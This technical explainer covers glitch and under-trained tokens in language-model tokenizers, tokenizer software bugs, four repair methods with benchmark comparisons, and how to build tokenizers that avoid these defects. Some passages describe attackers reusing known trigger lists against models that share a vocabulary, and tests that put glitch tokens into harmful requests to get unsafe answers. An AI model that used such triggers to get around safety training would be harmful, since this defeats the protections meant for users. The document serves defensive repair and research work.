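Shared failures are most dangerous when both models misread a string in the same way. If one reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and the other reads it as something unrelated, their disagreement reveals the problem. The string "fortawesome" is riskier, because two models could easily both read it literally as "fort" and "awesome".

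A reviewer model with an unrelated tokenizer reduces the risk, as long as that tokenizer splits the string into common pieces. A short program that compares the two strings byte by byte checks exact copying better than any model, and Tang and colleagues scored that task this way. A compiler can catch many wrong identifiers. Catching an answer about the wrong company requires an outside source, such as a product database.

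### A flaw in a shared image library

When many products copy a component, one fault in it can affect them all. A well-known example is the flaw that Google fixed in September 2023 in libwebp, its open-source library for reading and writing WebP images. Apple's security team and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had reported the flaw, and Google said attackers were already exploiting it.

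The error was in the code that reads WebP's lossless format, which saves space by giving common values short codes and rare values longer ones. Each file lists the lengths of its codes, and libwebp builds lookup tables from the list. The library reserved enough memory for the largest tables a valid file could need, but a malformed list could produce larger ones, and libwebp then wrote past the end of that memory. An attacker who controlled what it wrote there could make the program run their own code.

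Chrome, Firefox, Microsoft Edge, the desktop versions of Slack and Discord, and many other programs contained libwebp. Google at first described the flaw as one in Chrome, so other developers could not easily tell that it affected their programs. Most users had never heard of the library. The repair was simple by comparison, because each program was safe once Google corrected the code and the program's developer shipped the new version.

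### Where the comparison holds

Like a shared parsing library, a reused tokenizer is a component that developers copy from elsewhere, and it handles input before the rest of the system does. Someone who writes to a customer-service chatbot rarely knows which model answers, let alone where that model's vocabulary came from. Even the chatbot's developer may not know the vocabulary's origin, because companies often say little about the tokenizers of their closed models.

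Glitch tokens most resemble a flaw in a shared parsing library in that one list of triggers works on many products. An attacker could use a single malformed image against any program with the faulty version of libwebp, and " ForCanBeConverted" causes failures in ChatGPT and in several open models built on the same cl100k vocabulary. Anyone who knows which tokenizer a model uses can therefore start with triggers that others have found, much as a system administrator looks up known flaws in a library.

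### Where it breaks down

The faulty code in libwebp was the same in every installation. A glitch token's defect arises in training and exists in a particular model's weights, not in the vocabulary file, which is why GPT-J fails on " SolidGoldMagikarp" and GPT-2 does not. A list of glitch tokens from a related model is therefore only a guide to what to test, whereas a list of known flaws in a library identifies the vulnerable versions.

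An upstream correction cannot reach the trained models either. If OpenAI deleted " ForCanBeConverted" from cl100k, Qwen, StableLM2 and Llama 3 would not change, because they have their own copies of the vocabulary. If their developers adopted the new file, the tokenizer would split the string into pieces, and it would probably also split the longer entries that it builds from that token. Some of those pieces might work in one model and fail in another, so developers would have to test the change and rebuild the repair for every model, even among models that use the same vocabulary.

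The inputs also differ. The image that exploited libwebp broke the rules of its format, so a stricter check could reject it without affecting any valid image. "fortawesome", however, is a valid string that customers have reason to type. Land and Bartolo suggest removing problem tokens from the input as one form of protection. That may be acceptable for old Reddit usernames, but a shop needs to keep its product names in the input.

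A glitch token usually does much less harm than the libwebp flaw, which let an attacker take over a program. It usually produces a wrong answer, and the harm depends on what people or other software do with that answer. A person who reads it may be confused for a few minutes. An agent that uses it to choose which database record to change can cause a lasting error, but only within the permissions it already had.

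A wrong answer is also harder to detect than a crash. A program that writes outside its memory often crashes, and the operating system records the crash. If a model describes the wrong product, the logs contain only a normal-looking reply, and the error may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

### Bugs in tokenizer software

The programs that apply a vocabulary can have ordinary bugs, and these do behave like flaws in a parsing library, because many open models depend on the same code. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, its Tokenizers library implements the most used kinds of tokenizer and is also used in Transformers, the company's popular library for running models. Land and Bartolo found several such bugs while looking for under-trained tokens.

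| Where | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | An incompatible change in Tokenizers 0.14 helped make over 200 entries for spaces and line breaks unreachable | Tokenize with the same rules as the training text |
| Gemma | The software split HTML tags before it could match them to their special tokens | Google's Gemma team released a fix |
| Yi | The same problem with HTML tags | 01.AI advises against the "fast" version of the tokenizer |
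| StableLM2 | One version of the tokenizer could still produce entries for longer numbers, which the model had never seen | Disable the "slow" version |
| An open-source Wikipedia parser | It turned pictures of the English flag into emoji followed by invisible characters | Land and Bartolo submitted a fix, and the maintainers released it |

In OLMo's case, entries for several spaces in a row seem to take precedence over those that combine spaces with line breaks. This is the reverse of a glitch token, because many of the embedding rows are good but the software never uses them. A library update can make a model worse in this way without changing its weights.

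The StableLM2 bug could have been more serious. The model should receive numbers as single digits, so Land and Bartolo expected the entries for longer numbers to be unreachable, but at first their test could reach them. A user with the faulty version could therefore have typed an ordinary number and sent the model a token it had never seen in training. A configuration change was enough to make these entries unreachable again.

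Yi and StableLM2 call for opposite remedies. Transformers long offered two versions of many tokenizers, a slow one in Python and a fast one in Rust, which could split the same text differently. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes a redesign that has a single fast version and separates the tokenizer's code from its trained vocabulary. This removes one source of disagreement, but an error in the remaining version reaches more models at once, as an error in libwebp reached many programs.

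The bug in the Wikipedia parser behaved like a flaw in a shared library, but fixing it helps only with text processed afterwards. The fix does not remove the flag entries already in Command R's vocabulary or undo the bug's effects on the model's weights.

The same can happen with training code. *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026) describes a change to Transformers on 30 July 2026 that let UMT5, a multilingual text model, see the future tokens it was being trained to predict. Nothing crashed, and the bug stayed in the main version of the library for almost two months. Correcting the library fixes the problem for later training runs, but a model trained with the error would have to be trained again. Transformers supports over 750 types of model, so a change made for one can easily have side effects on another.

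Other faults in shared tokenizer software can slow or crash servers. In *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, Willison (2024) passes on a warning from the programmer Tom MacWright that OpenAI's tiktoken library takes disproportionately longer as its input grows, so a very long string could tie up a server. An issue about this had been open for more than a year at the time, and Willison advised shortening text by characters before tokenizing it. Special tokens have also crashed the shared software that companies use to serve models, according to Black Hat Europe's *Token Injection* (2025).

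The tokenizer's data files need the same care as its code. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a small change to them can increase the number of tokens per request, and so the bill, without any visible error. The extra cost may fall on only some languages. Comparing a file's checksum with the checksum of the developer's original shows whether the file has changed.

Comparing token IDs can distinguish a software bug from a glitch token. The tester tokenizes the failing text with the software and settings that the model's developer used for training, then compares the result with the IDs that the deployed system sends to the model. If the IDs differ, the problem may be in the software, and switching to the developer's version or fixing the bug upstream should solve it for every affected model. If they match, a software update will not help, and the tester can check for a glitch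 token by prompting the model with the suspect entry alone.

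## Repairing a model that is already trained

A fault in a model's weights needs a repair made for that model, and researchers have published four such repairs since 2024. GlitchProber corrects values that the model computes while it runs, GlitchEdit rewrites the token's embedding row, and GlitchCleaner adds a small trained adapter. GlitchPatch sends the model other tokens that spell the same text and leaves the model unchanged. All four start from a list of the model's glitch tokens, which must first be found with a scan or a prompt test.

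### Correcting activations while the model runs

Zhang and colleagues, who developed GlitchProber to detect glitch tokens from a model's activations, also use those activations for a repair. They adjust only the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each position separately. Attention weights link tokens to one another, so changing them could disturb the rest of the sentence. The repair has four steps:

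1. Run a random 10% of the normal tokens through the model and record the value of every MLP neuron in selected layers.
2. List the neurons whose value is above 1 for more than 99% of these tokens, and those whose value is never above 1.
3. Measure how far glitch tokens depart from this pattern. The average shortfall on the usually active neurons determines a number β, and the average excess on the usually quiet ones determines a number α.
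4. Whenever the model processes a glitch token, add β to each usually active neuron and divide each usually quiet one by α. The remaining layers continue from the corrected values.

With β = 1.5 and α = 4, a usually active neuron at 0.4 rises to 1.9, and a usually quiet one at 2.0 drops to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used these fixed values in a simpler version of the method, which repaired an average of 36.79% of glitch tokens in five models. Calculating the values for each model raised the average to 50.06%, ranging from 37.60% in Mistral-7B to 62.58% in Llama-2-7b-chat. In Llama-2 they corrected layers 19 to 28 of 32, because adjusting the layers closest to the output made the repair less effective.

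The correction uses the same β and α for every glitch token, so it can make a token's activations look normal but cannot give the model information about which letters the token contains. It probably helps only with tokens the model has already learned something about.

The repair also has side effects. Llama-2's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fan and colleagues tried the method on the same five models and found that Yi-6B-Chat's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 40.7% to 11.2%, while the other four changed by less than two points. Their simple implementation also cut Llama-2's speed from 66.3 to 11.8 tokens per second. The slowdown depends heavily on the implementation, since Tang and colleagues measured one of only about 9%.

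### Rewriting the token's embedding row

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues published with their GlitchQuiz tests, changes the model once, before anyone uses it, by mixing the glitch token's row with the rows of nearby normal tokens. It needs no training. When the group later compared repairs, they tried 1 to 10 neighbours and mixing weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and kept an edit only if the model's behaviour passed a check. For example, if a faulty row is (0.02, −0.01) and its neighbours average (0.60, −0.20), an equal mix gives (0.31, −0.105).

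The new row is closer to what the model's layers have learned to process, but its content comes from other tokens. If the model has partly learned a fragment, the neighbours are probably related strings, and the mix may be a fair approximation. If the row never moved from its random starting values, its neighbours are accidental, so the edit could give the string an unrelated meaning.

This may be why GlitchEdit does better at preventing erratic behaviour than at restoring the exact string. In its main published result, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 96.36% to 2.87%. The group's later test put a randomly drawn glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests per model. The unsafe rate started much lower, at 23.4%, and GlitchEdit cut it to 8.8%. GlitchCleaner, which repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit, cut it to 15.6%, and GlitchProber to 21.2%. The test did not include the same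 requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how many of the remaining unsafe answers the tokens caused.

The effect of editing a token's input embedding also depends on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings. In a tied model, the edit also changes the token's output score, which can alter how often the model writes the token. In an untied model, the output row keeps any fault it had, so the model may read the string correctly but still be unable to write it as one token. It can often write the string as several smaller tokens instead.

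### Adding an adapter that only some prompts switch on

GlitchCleaner uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of adjusting a large model cheaply. Training leaves the model's own weight matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

Fan and colleagues set both $r$, the width of the thin matrices, and the scaling constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to GlitchProber's) to 4, so the fraction equals 1. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a token from the glitch list. Otherwise it is 0, which removes the correction and leaves the original model.

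The adapters attach to the two input matrices of the MLP in each layer that GlitchProber corrects. In Llama-2-7b-chat, where a token's row has 4,096 numbers and each MLP has 11,008 neurons, one adapter has $4 \times (4{,}096 + 11{,}008) = 60{,}416$ weights. With two adapters in each of ten layers, the total is about 1.2 million weights, or 0.02% of the model's 6.74 billion.

Fan and colleagues trained the adapters on prompts that ask for a glitch token, paired with the correct answer. GlitchCleaner then repaired an average of 86.88% of the glitch tokens in the five models that Zhang and colleagues used, and 94% to 98% in three newer ones. With training data for spelling and counting, it repaired 94.43% of the spelling failures and 92.45% of the counting failures in Llama-2.

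These rates are probably too optimistic for real use, because the training pairs contain the same tokens and the same prompt wording as the test that identified the failures. An adapter could score well by learning to copy those strings in response to that one prompt. Some of the learning does carry over, since GlitchCleaner raised mean accuracy from 45.2% to 57.9% on Tang and colleagues' practical tasks (questions, copying and code).

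The gate also applies to whole prompts, so if a long document contains one listed token, every word in it passes through adapters trained to repeat odd strings. The measured effect is small. Average GSM8K accuracy fell from 31.43% to 31.04%, MMLU accuracy rose from 50.77% to 51.06%, and Llama-2's speed dropped by about 5%.

### Why deleting the merge rule fails

Companies that serve a model to customers often test one fixed set of weights thoroughly, and they must repeat the tests after any change inside the model. The tokenizer is easier to change. The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the model receives the two smaller tokens the rule would have merged.

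Tang and colleagues tried this on all the glitch tokens of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B at once, then tokenized every vocabulary entry again and repeated their three-task test.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The deletion fixed a large share of Llama's glitch tokens, about 8,100, and broke a small share of its normal tokens. Llama has about five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, so that small share came to about 10,300.

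Deleting the merge rule for a glitch token also breaks normal tokens that the tokenizer builds from it. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" breaks "Infrastructure", because the same rule applies whether "rastructure" is the final token or an intermediate step.

Deleting more rules did not consistently fix more glitch tokens, and it broke more normal tokens at every step. When Tang and colleagues also removed the rules for the pieces of each glitch token, the share of fixed tokens fell to 33.14% in Llama and rose to 44.23% in Qwen. When they went one level deeper, the share rose to 37.84% in Llama and fell to 38.61% in Qwen.

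Changing the IDs after tokenization avoids the damage, because "Infrastructure" is already a single token by then and stays as it is. The leftover-removal experiment on Qwen3 and Llama 3 also split fragments only after the normal tokenization. But replacing each glitch token with the two pieces from its last merge still fixes only 38% to 44% of them. Doing better requires choosing a good set of pieces for each token.

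### Can a model read text that is split differently?

Replacing IDs gives the model a sequence that its tokenizer would never produce. For example, " cat" may be one token, but " " followed by "cat" spells the same text, as do " ", "c" and "at". *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such splits matter by randomly splitting the tokens of whole prompts in 20 benchmarks, and also by splitting the text into single characters.

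| Model | Performance kept with random splits | Performance kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits generally did worse, so the replacement for a glitch token should use as few pieces as will work. But a repair splits only an occasional token, which should hurt performance much less than splitting a whole prompt.

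The tolerance seems to come from instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer users. Base models given text split into single characters produced barely readable output, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues found evidence that both kinds of model treat the unusual split as misspelled text. A base model continues in the same style, whereas a tuned model writes a normal answer. Tang and colleagues ran all ten of their models with chat formatting, so their results may not apply to base models.

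Most of this evidence is also in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the random splitting in 27 languages and six tasks. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. It fell most in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Many under-trained entries in large multilingual vocabularies are non-Latin, so a repair that works for English fragments needs separate testing on fragments from languages such as Thai or Korean.

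### How GlitchPatch chooses the replacement

GlitchPatch prepares a table of replacements in advance. For each glitch token it looks for the sequence of normal tokens that the model handles best:

1. List the possible spellings. The program takes the token's bytes and finds every way to cover them with vocabulary entries that passed all three tasks. If "ra", "structure", "str" and "ucture" are all normal tokens, "rastructure" has at least the spellings "ra" + "structure" and "ra" + "str" + "ucture". A spelling may add at most eight tokens.
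2. Rank the spellings with a cheap score and keep the best eight.
3. Put each of the eight into complete prompts. A spelling drops out unless the model passes three check prompts, one each for repeating, spelling and counting. Twelve further prompts, or probes, then measure how much it improves on the original token.
4. Take the best spelling and try it on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, the token keeps its original ID, and the program does not try the runner-up.

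The cheap score in step 2 adds up failure rates for the pieces, so a lower score is better:

$$J(p) = \sum_j \hat f(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_j \hat f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta(p)$$

Here $\hat f(v_j)$ is the fraction of three extra prompts in which the model fails on piece $v_j$, $\hat f(v_{j-1}, v_j)$ is the same fraction for two neighbouring pieces together, and $\Delta(p)$ is the number of tokens the spelling adds. Suppose the model never fails on one piece of a two-piece spelling, fails on the other a third of the time, and fails on the pair two thirds of the time. The spelling's score is $0.33 + 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.69$. A three-piece spelling with no failures scores 0.04 and ranks higher, although it is longer.

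In step 3, the program compares each spelling with the original token by its utility:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

$N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of probes that the model failed with the original token and now passes, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number that it passed before and now fails. The model originally passed $m_+$ of the $m = 12$ probes. The defaults are $\kappa = 2$, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $B = 8$, and the program accepts a spelling only if $U$ is above 0.05.

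Take a glitch token with which the model passes 4 probes and fails 8. A spelling that fixes 7 of the 8, breaks none and adds two tokens scores

$$U = \frac{7}{12} - 0 - 0.02 \times \frac{2}{8} = 0.583 - 0.005 \approx 0.578$$

If the spelling also breaks one of the four probes that worked, the middle term is $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$, and the utility drops to about 0.078. Breaking one probe lowers the utility here by as much as fixing six raises it. The spelling is still just above the threshold, so it would be chosen if no better one existed. Breaking two probes would lower the utility to about −0.42.

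With these defaults, the threshold matters only for spellings that break at least one probe. A spelling that fixes one probe and breaks none scores at least $1/12 - 0.02 = 0.063$, even with eight extra tokens. When Tang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0, the share of fixed tokens in Qwen3.8-27B rose from 87.50% to 90.23%, but the table then included more spellings that fix some probes and break others.

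The formula is undefined when $m_+$ is 0, so the program keeps the original token if the model fails all twelve probes. This is an odd choice, since replacing such a token could not make the model do worse on those probes, but it affects only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens.

When Tang and colleagues searched for spellings only among the pieces from a token's own merge history, instead of the whole vocabulary, the share of fixed tokens in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 73.82%. Keeping only one candidate after step 2, instead of eight, gave 71.83%. Keeping sixteen instead of eight raised the share by less than half a percentage point and took nearly twice the computation.

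Once the table is ready, the server tokenizes each prompt as usual, looks up every ID and swaps in the replacement where there is one. The new IDs decode to the same bytes, so the text does not change.

### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on ten models and counted a glitch token as fixed only if the model then passed all three tasks.

| Method | Repair rate in its own paper | Mean fix rate, ten models | Normal tokens broken | Mean preparation time | Slowdown |
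|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | main result is for safety | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | same comparison | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

(The ten models have about 1.58 million normal tokens between them. The preparation times are for eight A100 GPUs.)

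GlitchPatch lowered the average glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. It had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.50% on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% on Llama-3.1-70B. Its lead over GlitchCleaner ranged from 5 percentage points on GLM-4.7-Flash to 24 on DeepSeek-VL2.

The comparison is not independent. Kunsheng Tang and Peigui Qi are listed first on both the GlitchPatch paper and the earlier paper that introduced GlitchQuiz and GlitchEdit, so the same group designed the test, one of the competing methods and GlitchPatch itself. GlitchPatch also selects its replacements using prompts that test repetition, spelling and counting, the same three skills that the final test measures, though with different wording. Still, GlitchPatch did best on the practical tasks, which it had not used for selection, scoring about 10 points higher than GlitchCleaner on average. Fan and colleagues, a separate group,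 also found that GlitchCleaner repairs far more tokens than GlitchProber, although they copied GlitchProber's repair rates from the GlitchProber paper.

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did much worse here than in their own papers. The three-task rule is not the main reason, because counting only repetition failures gives 22.9% for GlitchProber and 68.3% for GlitchCleaner. Different models and prompts are more likely causes. In particular, some failures caused by GlitchProber's original bare question may be easy to correct.

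GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it leaves their IDs unchanged, so the model receives exactly the same input as before. GlitchCleaner should also break none, because its gate stays closed when a prompt contains no glitch token. It broke 713, which suggests that the version Tang and colleagues tested gated differently from the published design, or that the test prompts contained listed tokens.

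### What GlitchPatch leaves unrepaired

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5%) have no alternative spelling because they are short basic units or single bytes that no combination of normal tokens can cover. The fix rate rises with the number of possible spellings, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than fifty. Another 7.5% of the glitch tokens have a spelling but remain unrepaired, mostly because the best candidate's utility is too low.

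A table works for only one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), so two models need separate tables even if they share a tokenizer. After any fine-tuning or vocabulary change, the developer has to find the glitch tokens again and rebuild the table, which took 0.36 to 2.08 hours for the ten models.

GlitchPatch also does not replace glitch tokens that the model generates, because the server applies the table only once, to the prompt. Those tokens' IDs stay in the model's context for the rest of the answer.

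The prompts used to choose a spelling do not test whether the model understands the string. This matters most for tokens that fail only the counting task. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into characters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, so a split can improve counting even when the original token has no defect. Splitting a familiar word for this reason could slightly weaken its meaning. Unless the application counts letters, it is safer to leave these tokens out of the table.

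### Simpler measures

All four repairs require access to the token IDs or to the model itself, so anyone who can only send text to a hosted model cannot use them. Even with that access, a simpler measure is often enough.

**Filtering the input.** A program can tokenize each message and, if a listed ID appears, reject the message or delete the offending string. This is enough when nobody needs the strings, as with fragments that appear mainly in attacks.

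If the model only has to pass a name along, a program can replace the name with a placeholder such as "item 17" and restore it in the answer. This protects product codes and database fields without changing the model. It does not help when the user asks what the product is, because the placeholder does not identify the product.

A small change to the text sometimes avoids the glitch token. A model that mishandles "fortawesome" handles "fort awesome" correctly. This works for a short list of known names in questions, but not for code or exact copying, where the extra space would be an error.

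**Moving to a newer model.** Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. A planned upgrade may therefore remove many of the failures. However, upgrading from Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B made little difference, so it is worth testing the strings that matter on the new model before relying on an upgrade to fix them.

**Further training.** Training the whole model to repeat its glitch tokens can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 repetition questions, and its score fell from 45.3% to 22.9% on MMLU and from 12.9% to 0.9% on the HumanEval programming test. In a similar experiment by Fan and colleagues, the same model lost only about four points on MMLU, so the damage depends on how the training is done.

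Further training makes more sense for a developer who already plans to adapt the model and has plenty of ordinary text containing the strings, such as manuals that use the product names. Training then updates the embedding rows based on how the strings are actually used. The near-zero rows of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B began to change in this way when the model was trained on Telugu. A developer who also wants to replace tokens can train the model to handle unusual splits. Ghosh and Jyothi did this with LoRA, using text split in several ways. Training on English alone also made the models more tolerant of unusual splits in other languages, and sampling a wide variety of splits gave the best overall results.

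## Choosing or rebuilding a tokenizer before training

A developer can prevent most under-trained entries before training a model, which is easier than repairing them afterwards. There are four ways to get a tokenizer. The last column of the table gives the share of the vocabulary that failed Land and Bartolo's strict repetition test.

| Choice | Cost | Compatibility | Under-trained entries in existing models |
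|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a tokenizer | Almost none | Works with existing software and with data that others have tokenized | 0.14% (StableLM2), 0.20% (Phi-2), 0.35% (OLMo), 0.40% (GPT-J) |
| Copy and extend | Choosing the additions and training their rows | Old IDs keep their meaning; other models do not know the new ones | 0.43% (Llama 3 8B), 1.62% (Qwen1.5 32B) |
| Build one from the model's own text | A representative sample and the checks below | Standard software works; other projects' tokenized data does not fit | 0.02% (GPT-NeoX), 0.03% (Pythia), 0.26% (StarCoder2) |
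| Use bytes | Several times as many steps, or a special architecture | Tokenized data does not fit, and serving software needs changes | Very few, but other failures appear |

Reusing a tokenizer makes most sense when the new model's training text resembles the text the tokenizer was built from, as the gap between GPT-NeoX and OLMo suggests. When the texts differ, building a new vocabulary is usually worth the effort, because BPE needs only a sample of the text. Chizhov and colleagues built their code tokenizers from 0.25% of their collection, or about 140 megabytes. But nearly every suspect token they tested in their ordinary BPE vocabulary failed, so a new tokenizer needs checking too.

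### How extending a vocabulary adds defects

Extending a vocabulary keeps the original's bad entries and can add more. For example, Qwen's additions include Chinese and Korean characters too rare for a model to learn to use from ordinary training text.

Llama 3 added 28,000 entries to cl100k. If the 8-billion-parameter model failed on the cl100k entries as often as StableLM2 does, about 420 of its 556 confirmed failures would be new entries, or 1.5% of the entries added. The real split could be quite different, because the two models had different training text. One failure, "글상위", looks like a piece of "구글상위" ("top of Google"), a phrase from advertisements for search rankings.

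Adding useful words to a tokenizer's vocabulary also adds fragments of those words, such as the piece of Waseda University's name in Rakuten's Japanese vocabulary. Each long word can add several.

Adding entries can also make old ones appear less often in the training data. Suppose the original tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and the extension adds the whole word. The two old tokens then lose every occurrence that came from that word, and if they had few others, they become under-trained. A developer should therefore check the whole extended vocabulary, including the reused entries.

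### Checks before the main training run

A short program can find unreachable entries by decoding each ID to text, encoding the text again, and checking whether the same ID comes back. The developer should remove the unreachable entries or correct the rule that blocks them. Entries that contain part of a character need a separate list because they don't decode to a valid string that can be tested. The program should also confirm that the vocabulary includes all 243 bytes that can occur in valid UTF-8 text.

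The developer should count how often each vocabulary entry occurs in a sample of the training text. They must take the sample after all filtering and tokenize it with the finished tokenizer. If the sample has 10 billion tokens and the main run will use 1 trillion, an entry that occurs 10 times in the sample should occur about 1,000 times in the run.

There seems to be no accepted minimum count, but one can be roughly estimated from weight decay. With the example settings used earlier, an unused row loses half its length in about 23,000 steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, a token with 1,000 occurrences appears about every 100 steps, and its row shrinks by 0.3% between appearances. A token with 10 occurrences appears about every 10,000 steps, and its row shrinks by 26% between appearances. A floor of 1,000 is a reasonable starting point and can be adjusted after the trial run described below.

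These invented counts show how to apply it:

| Entry | Count in the sample | Documents | Estimate for the run | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " token" | 410,000 | 95,000 | 41 million | Keep |
| " includ" | 4 | 4 | 400 | Below the floor; a fragment |
| "});\r" | 0 | 0 | Probably under 300 | Below the floor; check how the text was cleaned |
| "BjKPZFq" | 2,000 | 1 | Unreliable | Remove, despite the high count |

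Multiplying by 100 works only if a string is spread evenly over the text. All 2,000 occurrences of "BjKPZFq" are in one file, so the rest of the training text may have none. A second minimum, such as appearing in at least 10 documents, catches these cases.

The sample also has to be large enough. A token exactly at the floor occurs 10 times on average in 10 billion tokens, so the chance of missing it is about 0.005%. In 1 billion tokens it occurs once on average, and the chance of missing it is 37%.

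In a test on recent code, 3,528 of the 32,768 entries (11%) in Chizhov and colleagues' ordinary BPE vocabulary never occurred. With their best modified version, 1,201 entries (4%) never occurred.

**3. Text should be cleaned identically at every stage**, including the tokenizer's sample, the model's training text and the messages that users send. One way to check is to run the same test file through all three and compare the token IDs. The file should contain Windows line endings, tabs, invisible characters and a control marker typed as ordinary text. Land and Bartolo recommend particular care with carriage returns and typed markers. They also suggest testing on a different body of text. If an entry is common there but missing from the training text, a cleaning error may have removed it.

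Scanning a small trial model can reveal under-trained tokens before the full training run. Chizhov and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters on two A100 GPUs for 60,000 steps, or 15.7 billion tokens. That was enough for a scan of the weights, with a few reserved tokens as references, to show large differences between vocabularies.

A trial run exaggerates the number of tokens the full model will fail on. A token that will occur 1,000 times in a trillion training tokens occurs only about 16 times in a trial of 15.7 billion, and small models tend to fail on more tokens. The trial is most useful for comparing candidate vocabularies and finding systematic errors. It can also test the chosen minimum token count by showing the count above which failures become rare.

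### Limiting the influence of one source

Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much each document can add to a pair's count, which would make it harder for a single file to create vocabulary entries. With a limit of 10, a pair that appears 1,000 times in one file would count as 10.

Chizhov and colleagues tested a related idea on code. For each pair they counted its occurrences $F$, the number of software repositories $R$ that contain it, and the number of programming languages $L$. Their best version joins the pair with the highest value of

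$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

Suppose that, within one language, one pair occurs 1,000 times in a single repository and another occurs 300 times across 150 repositories. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair before the second. Under the new rule, the first pair scores 0, because $\log 1 = 0$, and the second scores $300 \times \log 150 \approx 1{,}503$. If the formula used $\log(R+1)$, where $R$ is the number of repositories, the first pair would score 693 and could still enter the vocabulary later.

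| Rule for choosing the next merge | Bytes per token | Entries used in the test text | Confirmed failures, out of 646 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 3.623 | 29,240 | 640 |
| Ordinary BPE, skipping pairs found in fewer than 4 languages | 3.623 | 31,416 | 52 |
| $F \cdot \log(R+1)$ | 3.641 | 30,876 | 202 |
| $F \cdot \log R$ | 3.643 | 31,066 | 72 |
| $F \cdot \log R \cdot L$ | 3.642 | 31,567 | 44 |

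None of the changes made the tokenized text longer, and the resulting tokenizers run on standard BPE software. A strict minimum is riskier than a formula because BPE can run out of pairs before it fills the vocabulary, as happened when Chizhov and colleagues skipped every pair found in fewer than 30 repositories.

The evidence covers only code and very small models. For ordinary text, Chizhov and colleagues suggest counting documents or books instead of repositories. They advise against using the language factor for such text because human languages differ much more than programming languages do.

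### Dealing with fragments

Most of the failures left in the best version were fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve". *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) introduces Picky BPE, a method that removes fragments while BPE is building the vocabulary. After each merge, it checks what share of a piece's occurrences went into the new token. If "entucky" occurs 1,000 times and 980 of them follow a "K", the share is 0.98, so with a threshold of 0.9 the method deletes "entucky" and uses the free place for another entry. A deleted piece can return if it becomes frequent enough again.

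In translation tests, models with these vocabularies did as well as models with ordinary BPE or slightly better. But the tokenizer has to replay the deletions as well as the merges, so standard BPE software cannot run it. On the code test above, Picky BPE used only 28,673 entries, fewer than ordinary BPE. It took about 135 times as long to tokenize the text, though the time depends heavily on the implementation. For code, limiting the influence of single repositories seems to matter more than removing fragments.

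**Varying the splits during training.** BPE-dropout keeps the vocabulary but randomly skips merges when tokenizing the model's training text, so the model sees some fragments on their own. Suppose the tokenizer skips each merge 10% of the time and does not retry it. Building "entucky" takes six merges, so the tokenizer builds it and then skips the merge that adds the "K" in $0.9^6 \times 0.1 \approx 5\%$ of cases. If "Kentucky" occurs 10,000 times, "entucky" appears as its own token about 530 times.

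Skipping merges helps only with tokens that are pieces of common words. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" never occurs in the training text, skipping merges cannot produce any examples of it. It also splits the text into more tokens, so training takes more compute. Land and Bartolo note that direct comparisons on state-of-the-art models are lacking, so the benefit for a large model is uncertain.

A developer can safely delete a vocabulary entry that no later merge uses and let BPE add another in its place. If later merges do use the entry, deleting its rule would break them, as deleting "rastructure" would break the merge that produces "Infrastructure". It is better to split such an entry after tokenization, as Sun and colleagues do.

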